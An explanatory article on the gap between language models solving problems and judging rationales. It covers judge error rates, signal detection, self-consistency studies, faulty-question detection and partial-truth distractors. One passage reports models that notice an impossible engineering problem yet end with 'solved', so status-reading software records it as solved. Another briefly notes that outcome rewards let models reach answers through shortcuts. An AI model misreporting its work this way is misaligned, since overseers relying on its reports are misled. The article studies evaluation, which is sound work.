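# Why language models that can solve a problem still accept plausible wrong reasoning about it

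## Solving a problem and judging a rationale: what each task asks and how it is scored

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. People use these models to answer questions, prove theorems and write software, and also to check work, such as a student's solution or another model's output. Solving problems and checking solutions call on different abilities. A model can solve a problem correctly and still accept a wrong but plausible explanation for it.

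Many current models write out intermediate work before answering a hard question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and the Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as a stream of synthetic text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Sun, Yeo and colleagues point out in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a study of how reasoning models grade mathematics, that the chain is itself output and need not reflect the computation that produces the answer.

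Solving means producing an answer to a problem, usually with reasoning. Judging means deciding whether a given answer or rationale is right. A rationale is a written explanation for or against an answer. Other names for solving and judging in the literature include production and evaluation, or generation and verification.

Scoring a solver on a problem with one short answer only requires comparing its final answer with the known one. Scoring a judge requires more decisions. Sun and colleagues ask for a grade from 0 to 3 and count the verdict as correct if a flawless solution gets exactly 3 and a flawed one gets anything less. This rule is generous to the judge, because any deduction on a flawed solution counts as catching the flaw, even if the judge took the point off for something harmless. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues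 let the judge choose among four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", then merge the four into reject and accept. Their judges see an image, a question and a candidate answer, but no answer key.

### The answer and the reasoning are separate properties

Suppose the problem is to find the volume, in cubic centimetres, of a box that measures 1 cm by 2 cm by 3 cm. The right answer is 6. Four solutions show how either the answer or the reasoning can be right while the other is wrong.

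| Solution | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the edges: 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | right | valid |
| Adds the edges: 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | right | invalid |
| Works out the surface area, 2 × (2 + 3 + 6) = 22, and submits 22 | wrong | valid |
| Adds the edges and slips: 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 | wrong | invalid |

Reasoning is valid when each step follows from the premises of the problem or from earlier steps, whatever the final answer. Adding the edge lengths is invalid because nothing in the problem makes a volume equal to their sum. The method gives the correct answer of 6 only by luck. For a 2 by 2 by 2 box, it also gives 6, but the volume is 8.

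The surface-area solution is unusual because its reasoning is valid but its answer is wrong. Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so this can happen only if the error lies outside the steps, for example when the solver answers a different question or copies the result incorrectly. If the solution had added "so the volume is 22", that step would have been invalid, and so would the reasoning.

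Models reach right answers through faulty reasoning often enough to matter. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, warn that scoring only final answers can inflate a model's results, since models sometimes reach the right answer "through plausible but ultimately spurious inferences". They add that mathematicians typically reject a result derived by faulty reasoning even when the number is correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports a manual check of proofs from cases in which models had reached the correct final answer. The proportion of valid proofs differed substantially from model to model. So when a benchmark counts a problem as solved, it has usually checked only the final answer.

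When a rationale contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer, a judge can't detect the error by checking the answer. Sun and colleagues built their test set around such rationales.

### What training rewards

Much of a reasoning model's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely.

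In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a verifier finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. A verifier is any model or program that decides whether a solution is correct, and for arithmetic it can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers. Multiplying the edges of the box earns 1, and so does adding them, because both give the correct answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison of reward schemes on small models, notes that this kind of reward pushes a model towards correct answers however it reaches them, including through internal shortcuts. The model is also rewarded only for its own answers and never has to judge a rationale that someone else wrote.

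The alternative is to reward the steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term, gives one score to the whole response. Developers can use the step scores as the reward when they train a solver, or use the process reward model directly as a judge.

A solution's score depends on how its step scores are combined. The faulty box solution can be split into three steps, of which only the second is wrong: the edges are 1, 2 and 3; the volume is the sum of the edges; 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* sets the process reward at the share of correct steps, so this solution still scores two thirds. Sun and colleagues apply a stricter rule when they use process reward models that output a probability for each step as judges. If the lowest step score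 is below 0.5, the verdict is "incorrect". One wrong step is then enough to reject the solution, provided that the model gives that step a low score.

Outcome rewards remain popular for practical reasons. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, cites their low cost and high reliability, and describes step-level scoring as prone to subjectivity and inconsistency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that step rewards are harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit when designers specify them badly. Outcome rewards are sparse, however, so a score of zero after a failed forty-step attempt does not show which step went wrong.

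### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance is judging a wrong rationale to be right. False rejection is judging a right rationale to be wrong. Each has its own rate with its own denominator: the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong rationales that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound ones that it rejects. (Some work counts smaller units. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same two rates to single items on a marking checklist.)

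Now give four judges the same 100 rationales, 50 of them sound and 50 wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts on the 50 sound | Correct verdicts on the 50 wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 0 (0%) | 50 (100%) | 50% |
| Lenient | 42 (84%) | 25 (50%) | 67% |
| Strict | 25 (50%) | 42 (84%) | 67% |

A judge that accepts every rationale can't tell sound ones from wrong ones, but it scores 100% on a test that contains only sound rationales. Rejecting everything also scores 100% if all the rationales are wrong. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models that read images will confirm false claims about a location, discards raw accuracy for this reason. On a mixed test, the score depends on the proportions. With 80 sound rationales and 20 wrong ones, a judge that accepts everything scores 80% only because 80% of the rationales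 are sound.

The lenient and the strict judge have the same overall score and arguably the same skill, but they differ in their acceptance threshold, which is how convincing a rationale must seem before a judge accepts it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates this threshold from the ability to tell right from wrong. In this theory, each rationale gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is sound. Sound rationales give more evidence on average, but some unsound ones give more than some sound ones. The judge accepts any rationale whose evidence is above the judge's threshold.

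Write H for the share of sound rationales that the judge accepts and F for the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F), the ability to tell the two groups apart;
- c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), the position of the threshold, where a negative value means a lenient judge and a positive value a strict one.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the lenient judge, H is 0.84 and F is 0.50, so d′ is about 1 and c is about −0.5. For the strict judge, H is 0.50 and F is 0.16, so d′ is again about 1 but c is about +0.5. The two judges therefore have equal ability, but the lenient one accepts 25 wrong rationales and the strict one accepts 8. Moving either threshold to the midpoint would raise the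 overall score only to about 69%. The formulas assume that the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, and they give no finite value for a judge that accepts or rejects everything.

A judge's threshold for accepting answers can shift with little change in its accuracy. Cai and colleagues had 14 models judge the same answers about images with and without a plausible explanation attached. With a plain justification, the average share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers that they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The second change offset most of the first, so overall accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. On average, the judges had become more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

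Strict grading can also reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks prose proofs using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Of 56 proofs that human experts rated fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%.

### Why people expect judging to be the easier task

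A hard sudoku can take an hour to complete, but checking the solution takes seconds. Basu and Sabin (2026) use the puzzle in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* to explain the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe it can't. Wei uses the same puzzle in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* to support his claim that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve.

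The gap between finding an answer and checking it is wider in bigger problems. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. But to check a given list of 300 names, a computer need only look up 44,850 pairs. Another example came in July 2026, after the AI model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a polynomial map has an inverse. On his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brief calculation confirms the counterexample, while a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

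The same argument seems to carry over to reasoning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) represents each intermediate conclusion as a point and each valid inference as an arrow between points. A solver has to find a route from the premises to the conclusion, while a judge is given the route and only has to check that every arrow on it exists. People's behaviour fits this picture, at least on easy material. When Sun and colleagues gave school-level problems to 195 adults, the participants spent significantly less time grading solutions than solving problems.

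But this intuition comes from puzzles that have a complete, quick test. A sudoku solution is right if every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and the printed clues are unchanged. P versus NP concerns only problems that have such a test. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

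A rationale in ordinary prose has no fixed list of things to check. The judge must decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones, often by filling in what the writer left unstated, and a bad step is worded as confidently as a sound one. In the *LeanSide* user studies, 57 of 137 proofs contained at least one erroneous step, and an incorrect proof often had only one or a few. Confirming an error tends to be easy once somebody points to it, but noticing it unprompted among sound steps is hard.

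Making a judge more suspicious has limited benefit, because its false objections add up over a long rationale. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to a sound step 3% of the time, independently at each step, and rejects a rationale after any objection. It will reject 26% of sound ten-step rationales. To lower that rate, the judge must object less often, and it will then miss some real errors it would have caught.

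Writing a proof in a formal language makes it checkable in the way a sudoku solution is, since a program can verify every step. The difficulty is then in translating the mathematics into that language correctly. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, discusses the AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 and warns that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended. It also says that most of the accompanying papers were hard to read even for experts.

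A judge that is good at solving problems can also work out the answer itself and compare. For the box, this quickly rules out 7 and 22, but it also accepts 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

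## The gap between solving and judging, and cases where it runs the other way

The gap between solving and judging can be measured in two ways. The average gap is the share of problems a model solves minus the share of solutions it judges correctly. The per-problem gap is the share of the problems it solved on which it then gave a wrong verdict. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and judges one solution to each problem, giving the right verdict on 80. Its average gap is zero, but its per-problem gap could be anywhere from zero, if all 20 wrong verdicts fall on problems it couldn't solve, to a quarter, if they all fall on problems it solved.

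### The Generative AI Paradox

An influential early statement of the problem came from West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Training teaches models directly to reproduce expert-like work, and the hypothesis is that they can therefore learn to produce such work without understanding it equally well. People, on this view, nearly always need the understanding first. Formally, for a task t:

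g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g measures how well a person or a model produces outputs, u measures how well they understand outputs of that kind, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. So if a person and a model write equally good summaries, the person should be noticeably better at understanding summaries.

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, the model picks the correct response from a set of candidates, on a task it can also do by writing its own response. In the interrogative test, the model answers questions about something it has just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends building a house spend years sketching designs, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

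For the selective test, the researchers used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowd workers rated written responses and did the choosing task. At least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing but trailed them at choosing on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7. The difficulty of the wrong options mattered a great deal. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong options were off topic but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate on both.

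These results do not show that models judge worse than they solve. The hypothesis is about how far models fall short of people, so a model could be better at choosing than at producing and still fit it. This is roughly what happened in the image tests, where the systems that matched pictures to captions were less accurate than people but more accurate than the system that drew the pictures. West and colleagues also did not measure a human baseline for the interrogative test, but assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own work almost perfectly.

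*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) tested models on answering 905 trivia questions and on marking other models' answers to the same questions without an answer key. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and gave the right verdict on 80% of the answers it marked. Most of that gap came from marking the answers of Vicuna-13b, a weak model that often added invented questions to its answers. GPT-4 judged 64% of Vicuna's answers correctly, compared with 88% of GPT-3.5's and 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. PaLM-2 was slightly better at judging than at answering, with an average of 70% for judging and 66% for answering.

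On questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, it accepted 118 of 578 wrong answers (20%) and rejected 356 of 1,658 right ones (21%). GPT-3.5 accepted 221 of 323 wrong answers (68%) to questions it had answered correctly. Even when GPT-4 marked its own correct answers, it gave about 7.7% of them a mark other than "correct".

Oh and colleagues also found the reverse. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly and another model correctly, GPT-4 accepted the correct answer in 35 of 45 cases. It may not have known these answers beforehand, because recognising an answer can be easier than recalling it, and a lenient judge accepts right answers along with wrong ones. PaLM-2 accepted the highest share of such correct answers, 89%, and was also the most prone to accepting wrong ones.

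### Are the two scores on one scale?

An 88% score for solving is hard to compare with an 80% score for judging. A judge that tosses a coin is right about half the time, while someone who guesses at trivia questions is almost never right. Equal scores therefore don't mean equal skill, and it is unclear what the 8-point difference measures.

The problem gets worse when the two tasks use different metrics. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve mathematics problems and then find the first wrong step in a given solution. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of the problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but the reported gap of 88.2 points is this accuracy minus an F1 score. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so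 it is close to zero whenever either accuracy is.

The rule for flawed solutions was also strict, because a verdict counted as right only if it gave the exact number of the first wrong step. On a problem asking for tan 315°, GPT-4 identified the same false claim as the human annotator, but it numbered the step 3 and the label was 2. The labels count from zero, so both numbers may refer to the same step.

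Zhang and colleagues found that the models judged better on problems they could solve. On MATH, a harder set, GPT-5 correctly judged 70.5% of solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6% of solutions to problems it had not. This association is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models passed most flawless solutions and located very few errors. Their accuracy on any group of problems therefore depends mainly on how many of its solutions were flawless, and easier problems probably have more flawless solutions. GPT-5's score for solving MATH, 30.5%, is also implausibly low, which casts doubt on how the study marked final answers.

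*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) met the objection by scoring both tasks on the same answers. A model writes several answers to a question. Its solving score is the mark of one answer picked at random, and its judging score is the mark of the answer the model picks as best. Both scores use the same metric, and the paper subtracts the solving score from the judging score to compare them.

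One study tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the judging score was not significantly higher than the solving score. On GSM8K, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model scored 28.3% when solving problems and 22.8% when choosing among its own answers, while GPT-4-turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%.

A difference of zero means the model chose among its own candidate answers no better than a random pick would. That is a stronger negative result than "judging is no better than solving" suggests. But the choice can't change the score when the candidates are all right or all wrong, and GPT-4-turbo had at most 6.4 points to gain on GSM8K. The strongest models showed small gains on nearly every task, and this design would tend to understate them.

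The model had found the experiment's wrong answers likely, which makes them hard to reject. When Jiang and colleagues replaced them with obviously unsuitable ones, such as answers to a different trivia question, the judging scores rose, on trivia by a large margin. Two older models from the Flan family, which were pretrained differently, also gained about 4 to 6 points from choosing on the trivia and truthfulness tasks. So the lack of benefit from judging depends on the wrong answers offered and on the model.

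### Asking whether a model agrees with itself

Another way to avoid the problem of scales is to look only for contradictions instead of comparing scores. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

A model that approved everything would never contradict itself in this way, so Li and colleagues sometimes asked for a right answer and sometimes for a wrong one, which made the consistent verdict vary between "true" and "false". In other tasks they shuffled the order of two options. GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Its rate ranged from 95.3% on trivia to 52% on writing in the voice of a given persona. When Li and colleagues trained the open model Alpaca-30B on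 its own consistent pairs, its rate rose from 60% to over 90%, and its verdicts became somewhat more accurate.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the idea to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew questions from five benchmarks and had each model name the concept behind a question, such as Bayes' rule. The model then wrote something to a specification and, in a separate call, had to confirm or use what it had written. The study included 12 kinds of test, 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances.

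Chance agreement differs between tests, so the score corrects for it. If C is the observed rate of agreement and p is the rate expected by chance, then:

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and anything below chance is negative. For a yes-or-no verdict, p is 1/2, so an observed rate of 0.79 becomes (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.58.

In one of the four tests that concern rationales, the model must give a right answer with a wrong explanation and present the explanation as sound. The prompt gives the example of answering 4 to 2 + 2 and explaining that carrying a unit makes the sum five. The same model then gets the question and the text, and must judge whether the text combines a right answer with wrong or misleading reasoning. Among multiple-choice questions, Mancoridis and Hitzig counted only those the model had already answered correctly, so the test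 comes close to measuring the per-problem gap.

| What the model had to write | Observed agreement | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | 0.46 | −0.08 |

These are averages over the ten models, whose scores vary widely. On right answers with wrong explanations, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. The models did worst on incomplete explanations, where agreement was slightly below chance.

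These four tests don't show that GPT-4o is a perfect judge of explanations, because the judge can answer only yes or no, and "yes" is the consistent reply in all of them. A model that always said yes would score 1.00 on every test. The random mixture of requests that Li and colleagues used would expose such a model, but this design doesn't. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

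GPT-5's low score is ambiguous in a different way. It scored 0.82 when the explanation was supposed to be right, so it was not answering no every time. But when it denied that an explanation was wrong, it may have missed the error, or it may have failed to write an erroneous explanation in the first place. An audit of 200 outputs checked whether they followed the instructions in form, but deliberately not whether their content was correct. In one medical example from the incomplete-explanation test, GPT-5 diagnosed a knee disorder from the patient's age, injury and symptoms, left out the scan result given in the question, and then denied that its explanation was incomplete. Whether that was a failure of judging or of writing depends on how well the other findings support the diagnosis on their own.

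A model can also be consistent and wrong. One that treated volume as the sum of the edges would write 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for the box and then approve that answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for a similar effect in medicine, using 215 physician-confirmed mistakes by AI models. For each model and medical concept, they compared how many of the related mistakes the model repeated with its average consistency over all 12 tests.

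The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after an adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma. The estimated coefficient is 1.116 on a logistic scale, so a model that scored 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The p-value is 0.036 with standard errors that allow for similarities within each model.

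The result depends on a comparison across about ten models. Within a single model, the coefficient drops to 0.147, so consistency on a concept did not significantly predict mistakes on that concept. Without the incomplete-explanation test, the main coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant by the stricter calculation.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compare that test to clinical advice that points in the right direction but omits an urgent warning. The test's role is puzzling because a high score means that the model did call its own explanation incomplete, which should go with fewer omissions. A model that generally tends to say yes could score high without recognizing that its explanation is incomplete, though this tendency alone would not explain the clinical mistakes.

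### Finding the fault only when asked to look

So far the failures have mostly been in judging, but a model that can identify a fault when asked to judge a question can also go along with it when asked to solve the question. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied this with questions that have no valid answer. One asks how many clubs are in some decks of cards that contained 543 clubs before Jake took 561 of them and put 111 back. GPT-4 calculated 93 when asked to solve it, but when asked whether the question had a problem, it objected that Jake held more cards than existed.

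The questions come from FaultyScience, a set of more than 15,000 that about 100 students contributed. They contain contradictions, false premises, missing information or nonsense. For the test set, Ahn and colleagues took 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently labelled as faulty, 125 from each of eight disciplines. They presented each question in three ways: asking only for an answer, asking for an answer but telling the model to state anything that prevented one, and asking directly whether the question had a fault.

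| Model | Plain request | Request with a hint | Asked about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The percentages are the shares of faulty questions in which the model recognised the fault. Qwen2.5-72B's share rose from about 10% to 95% when only the wording of the request changed.

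Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 identified a fault in the question when asked about it but ignored the fault when solving. In about 35% of the pairs, GPT-4 went straight to the arithmetic, as in the cards example. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that could be answered. One question wrongly treated quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, as the same thing, then asked about enthalpy in metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the error. In about 12%, it gave a helpful-sounding reply to a question that made little sense.

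The right-hand column overstates how well these models judge. Every question in the test set is faulty, so the test rewards models for rejecting everything, and the prompt suggests that there may be a fault to find. Without sound questions in the test, nobody can tell how much of the 95% comes from skill and how much from the prompt's wording making the models more willing to reject.

Ahn and colleagues' proposed remedy offers a partial answer. They train a model to decide first whether to answer a question or diagnose it. Qwen's score on plain requests rose from 10.8% to 67.8% after training on its own outputs, and to 42.7% after training on GPT-4's. The version trained on GPT-4's outputs diagnosed about 13% of a set of sound questions about causation instead of answering them, but did this for none of a set of difficult science questions.

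In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models, several of them from 2026, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems that they wrote. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other is physically impossible because a single value or assumption was changed. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

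In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't hold the beam down, and the loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows this end moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra replied that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading contradicted the mechanics, set it aside, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the false reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

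Three models, including GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. The models rarely rejected the solvable versions, except for gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 solvable and 10 impossible problems, each time giving the difficulty of the calculation as its only reason. So most of the current models did not reach high rejection rates by rejecting everything.

The remaining failures show that a model can identify a fault without rejecting the problem. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of them answered a repaired version of the problem. An engineer who read the full reply would see the warning, but software that read only the final status would record the problem as solved. This evidence is narrow. Eight of the 12 cases involve the beam on the bed, where ignoring the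 gauge is a natural repair, and AI raters rather than engineers classified the replies. Still, it suggests that some replies counted as failures in studies of this kind come from models that had identified the flaw.

### Why "judging is harder" is too simple

In both directions, a model fails to challenge something plausible but wrong, although it can produce what it needs to do so when prompted differently. The error is in the answer when GPT-3.5 accepts a wrong answer to a trivia question it can answer, and in the question when Qwen calculates with an impossible premise. The model has difficulty using in one role what it can do in the other, and either solving or judging can be the weaker role.

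Yang and Wang found that models with similar solving ability can differ widely in how well they judge. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate test problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. If judging were simply harder than solving, we would not expect such a large difference. Across all 14 models, solving and rejecting had a rank correlation of 0.70, so the two abilities are related, but one does not determine the other.

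The gap measured for a model can also change between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a run about a day later, while still solving nearly as many of the solvable ones as before. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its behaviour varies that much.

The form of the reply also mattered. In a parallel run, they replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the model to check anything. Opus 5 now rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 30 instead of 9, but it solved only 19 of the solvable problems, down from 24. Sonnet 5.5 went from 27 to 30 on the impossible problems and from 29 to 25 on the solvable ones.

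Yang and Wang therefore also counted joint successes, the pairs in which a model both solved the solvable version and rejected the impossible one. This avoids subtracting one score from another, and a model that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The new reply format raised the count from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8. For Sonnet 5.5, the count fell from 26 to 25 because the loss in solving slightly outweighed the gain in rejection.

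## Wrong rationales built from partial truths

How often a judge accepts a wrong answer depends heavily on how the answer is wrong. In the test by West and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 had far more trouble with subtly wrong summaries than with off-topic ones. Exam writers write subtly wrong answer options, called distractors, to attract people who reason badly.

Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, call a distractor plausible if students with flawed or incomplete understanding are likely to choose it. The research they review links plausibility both to similarity in meaning to the right answer and to real misconceptions. A writer can easily make a distractor similar by changing the surface of the right answer, for example by turning 4/3 into −4/3. Basing one on a misconception takes more work, because the writer has to pick a mistake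 that students really make and carry it through an otherwise correct solution. For instance, a student who forgets to invert the divisor will calculate 1/3 ÷ 1/2 as 1/6 instead of 2/3.

Zengaffinen and colleagues analysed 240 records of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, writing distractors for school mathematics. The models typically solved the problem correctly, listed likely mistakes, worked through them and then picked the most plausible results. A wrong rationale made this way is a correct one with a single change, so most of its steps are sound.

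A partial-truth distractor is a true statement misapplied to the question. It can be even harder to find fault with, because every statement that supports it may be true.

### Coffee, smoking and a missing condition

Suppose a reading test contains this invented passage:

> Over ten years, coffee drinkers had fewer heart attacks than people who drank no coffee, but only if they did not smoke.

The question asks which conclusion the passage supports. One wrong option is that smokers benefit from drinking coffee, and it comes with this rationale:

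> According to the passage, coffee drinkers had fewer heart attacks than people who drank no coffee. Smokers who drink coffee are coffee drinkers. Therefore, smokers benefit from drinking coffee.

The first sentence repeats the passage word for word, and the second is true by definition. The writer dropped the condition "but only if they did not smoke", which excludes exactly the people the conclusion is about. Some invented numbers show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

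| Group of 1,000 people | Heart attacks |
|---|---|
| Non-smokers who drank coffee | 20 |
| Non-smokers who drank none | 30 |
| Smokers who drank coffee | 60 |
| Smokers who drank none | 60 |

Across both groups, coffee drinkers had 80 heart attacks and non-drinkers had 90. The quoted words are therefore true even for the whole population, but coffee made no difference among smokers.

To catch this error, a judge has to go back to the complete sentence in the passage, because nothing in the rationale shows that a condition is missing. The judge then has to look for words that restrict the sentence, such as "only", "unless" or "except", and check whether the case in the conclusion meets the restriction. Checking that the quotation is accurate, or that the rationale keeps to the passage's vocabulary, would not catch the error.

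The word "benefit" in the rationale also implies that coffee prevents heart attacks, but the passage reports only that some coffee drinkers had fewer of them. A judge could reject the rationale for this reason without noticing the missing condition. A judge who already thinks coffee is healthy may be more likely to accept the argument, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

### How ESTBook breaks down questions and distractors

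*Are LLMs Ready for English Standardized Tests?* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ESTBook, a benchmark of 10,576 questions of 29 types. The questions come from practice material for five tests: the SAT (undergraduate admission), the GRE (graduate admission), the GMAT (business school admission), and TOEFL and IELTS (English proficiency of non-native speakers). Some questions include tables, images or recordings.

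The May 2025 version examines how well models solve the questions. A later revision tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and adds an experiment on distractors.

Tang and colleagues divide the solution of every question into three steps, which depend on the kind of task.

| Task | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Identify the subject | Understand the text or recording | Extract the relevant part |
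| Reasoning about meaning | Parse the meaning | Find what the logic applies to | Resolve the meaning in context |
| Reasoning about structure | Parse the grammar | Match the text | Predict the missing part |
| Interpreting data | Set the goal | Read the table or chart | Analyse the data |
| Calculating | Model the problem | Write it as mathematics | Compute |
| Comparing | Identify what to compare | Apply the constraints | Evaluate the relationship |

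They took the steps from the explanations that test publishers print with the answers. They used a program to analyse the grammar of each explanation, then assigned its clauses to steps using a list of cue phrases such as "according to the passage". They avoided language models for this to keep the models' own errors out of the benchmark.

They also sorted the distractors into four types. The examples below are invented and use the coffee passage and its numbers.

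| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | States the opposite of the text or data | Among non-smokers, coffee drinkers had more heart attacks |
| Out of scope | Relies on information that the question does not give | Coffee prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure |
| Partial truth | Repeats the text accurately but misapplies it | Smokers who drink coffee have fewer heart attacks |
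| Calculation error | Contains a common slip or a misapplied formula | A fall from 30 heart attacks to 20 is a fall of 10% |

Simple programs assigned these labels too. A wrong option that shares many words with the passage usually counts as a partial truth. An option counts as a direct contradiction if the official explanation points to a mismatched "not" or "never". It counts as a calculation error if its number matches a half-finished calculation. Tang and colleagues describe no rule for options that are out of scope. Educators checked a random subset of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, like the adjusted agreement that Mancoridis and Hitzig used.

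Word overlap is only a rough sign of a partial truth. "Coffee prevents heart attacks in people who do not smoke" shares most of its words with the passage, but it is wrong because its causal claim is not in the passage. Some of the difference between distractor types may therefore reflect wording rather than logic.

### Accepting and rejecting distractors

Tang and colleagues gave models the wrong options, each with a rationale, and asked them to accept or reject each one. A model scored zero for any wrong option it accepted. The researchers broke the results down by the three steps and compared them with how well the models carried out the same steps when solving problems.

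Tang and colleagues report that how well a model solves problems is clearly independent of how well it resists distractors. GPT-5 and Claude solved problems well but did noticeably worse when they had to reject distractors with carefully written rationales. On tasks about meaning, distractors that used partial truths caused severe drops in performance. They conclude that language models work as "plausible reasoners rather than logical discriminators", meaning that the models are good at producing reasoning that sounds right but unreliable at separating valid reasoning from invalid.

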